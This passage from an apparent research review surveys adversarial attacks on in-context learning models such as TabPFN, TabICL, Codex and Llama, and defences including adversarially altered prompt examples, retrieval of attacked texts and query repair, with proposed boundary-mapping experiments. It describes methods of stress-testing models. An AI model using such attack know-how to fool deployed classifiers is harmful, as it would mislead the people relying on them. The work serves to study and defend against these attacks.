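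Wang and colleagues found the opposite for attacks on the examples. These attacks succeeded more often as the number of examples rose, for all twelve combinations of model and dataset. But the attacker could edit every example, so a longer prompt also gave the attacker more examples to edit. Anwar and colleagues separated these effects in their regression tests. Longer prompts made the model more robust when the attacker could alter a fixed number of examples, but not when the attacker could alter a fixed proportion of them.

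Increasing the number of examples from 1,000 to 10,000 usually made little difference to query attacks on the table models. The main exception was TabPFN on the loan data, where robustness fell sharply. Djilani and colleagues suspect overfitting to the sampled rows. Another possible explanation comes from nearest-neighbour theory, in which noisy labels make margins shrink as examples accumulate. Loan outcomes were the hardest of the three to predict, so their labels may be noisy. However, TabICL showed no similar fall on the same data.

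#### Adversarial examples in the prompt

Djilani and colleagues then used attacks to improve the examples. They repeatedly altered some of the labelled rows to fool the model and replaced the originals with the altered rows, keeping the correct labels. They did not change the model's weights.

Under the strongest attack, TabPFN's accuracy on positive cases rose from 9.0% to 41.2% on loans, from 25.2% to 69.4% on web addresses, and from 30.8% to 51.5% in intensive care. TabICL improved by similar amounts. TabPFN's precision (the share of its positive labels that were correct) fell by no more than about 1.6 percentage points, so its gains did not come just from labelling more cases positive. Fine-tuning the weights on attacked rows helped much less.

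The gains depended on using a strong attack to make the examples. On web addresses, rows altered with only the gradient attack protected TabPFN almost completely against that attack but hardly at all against the full attack, which left it at 25.9%. Even the better defence might look weaker against a longer search.

Codex benefited much less from altered examples. When Zhuo and colleagues added altered copies to a prompt with ten geography examples, the share of correct answers that stayed correct under attack rose from 77.3% to at most 78.5%. Adding ten ordinary examples instead raised it to 78.7%. On a second dataset, about academic papers, the best altered copies did slightly better than ordinary examples, at 56.6% compared with 56.0%.

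Differences in method can explain the different results. Djilani and colleagues had thousands of examples and designed the altered rows to exploit the model's actual errors, so the new points marked where the boundary was wrong. The changes to the Codex examples were general, such as typos and paraphrases, and there were only a few of them.

Yu and colleagues report that adding attacked texts to the collection from which the system retrieves examples reduced attack success by 15% compared with their baselines. Retrieval may make this approach work for text because the system can pick attacked texts that resemble the query.

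Another option is to repair the query before answering it. Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Prompting*, gave a model pairs of original and altered questions and had it write an instruction for correcting such changes. Adding irrelevant facts to arithmetic questions lowered average accuracy from 84.3% to 58.9%, and the full method raised it to 74.0%. A language model made the alterations without searching for the most damaging ones, so this tests tolerance for messy input more than security.

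### The missing measurement

None of the studies reviewed here measures both boundary roughness and attack success on the same model and task. Llama 2 7B has been tested for both, but on different tasks. Zhao and colleagues found that its decision maps were fragmented when the inputs were pairs of numbers, and Yu and colleagues found that it was easy to attack when the inputs were text.

Even on the same task, finding one model that has a rough boundary and is vulnerable to attack would not show that one causes the other, because a weak signal from the examples can produce both. Comparing several models would help only if they faced equally strong attacks and had similar accuracy, since less accurate models tend to have smaller gaps. Training that smooths the boundary may also move it, as adversarial training did for image classifiers.

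A two-dimensional experiment could deal with most of these problems with little compute. Researchers could map Llama 3 8B's predictions before and after the fine-tuning on 1,000 tasks, using the same prompts, and measure the distance from each correctly labelled test point to the nearest wrong label. These distances would show how often the best possible attack would succeed at each size of change, down to the resolution of the grid, so the result wouldn't depend on the attacker's skill.

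Researchers could also use the maps to test the islands' effect directly, by giving every cell the majority label of the three-by-three block around it. This erases single-cell islands but leaves a straight edge in place. A sharp fall in the attack success rate on the cleaned map would mean that the islands caused most of the vulnerability, while little change would mean that the attacks were mostly crossing the main boundary.

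For tables with many features, researchers could start from the successful attacks. They could draw a line from an original row through its adversarial version and query the model at steps beyond the adversarial version. If the original label soon returned, the attack had probably landed in a narrow region such as an island. If the wrong label persisted, the attack had more likely crossed a broad boundary. Only numerical features could change along the line, because categories have no intermediate values.
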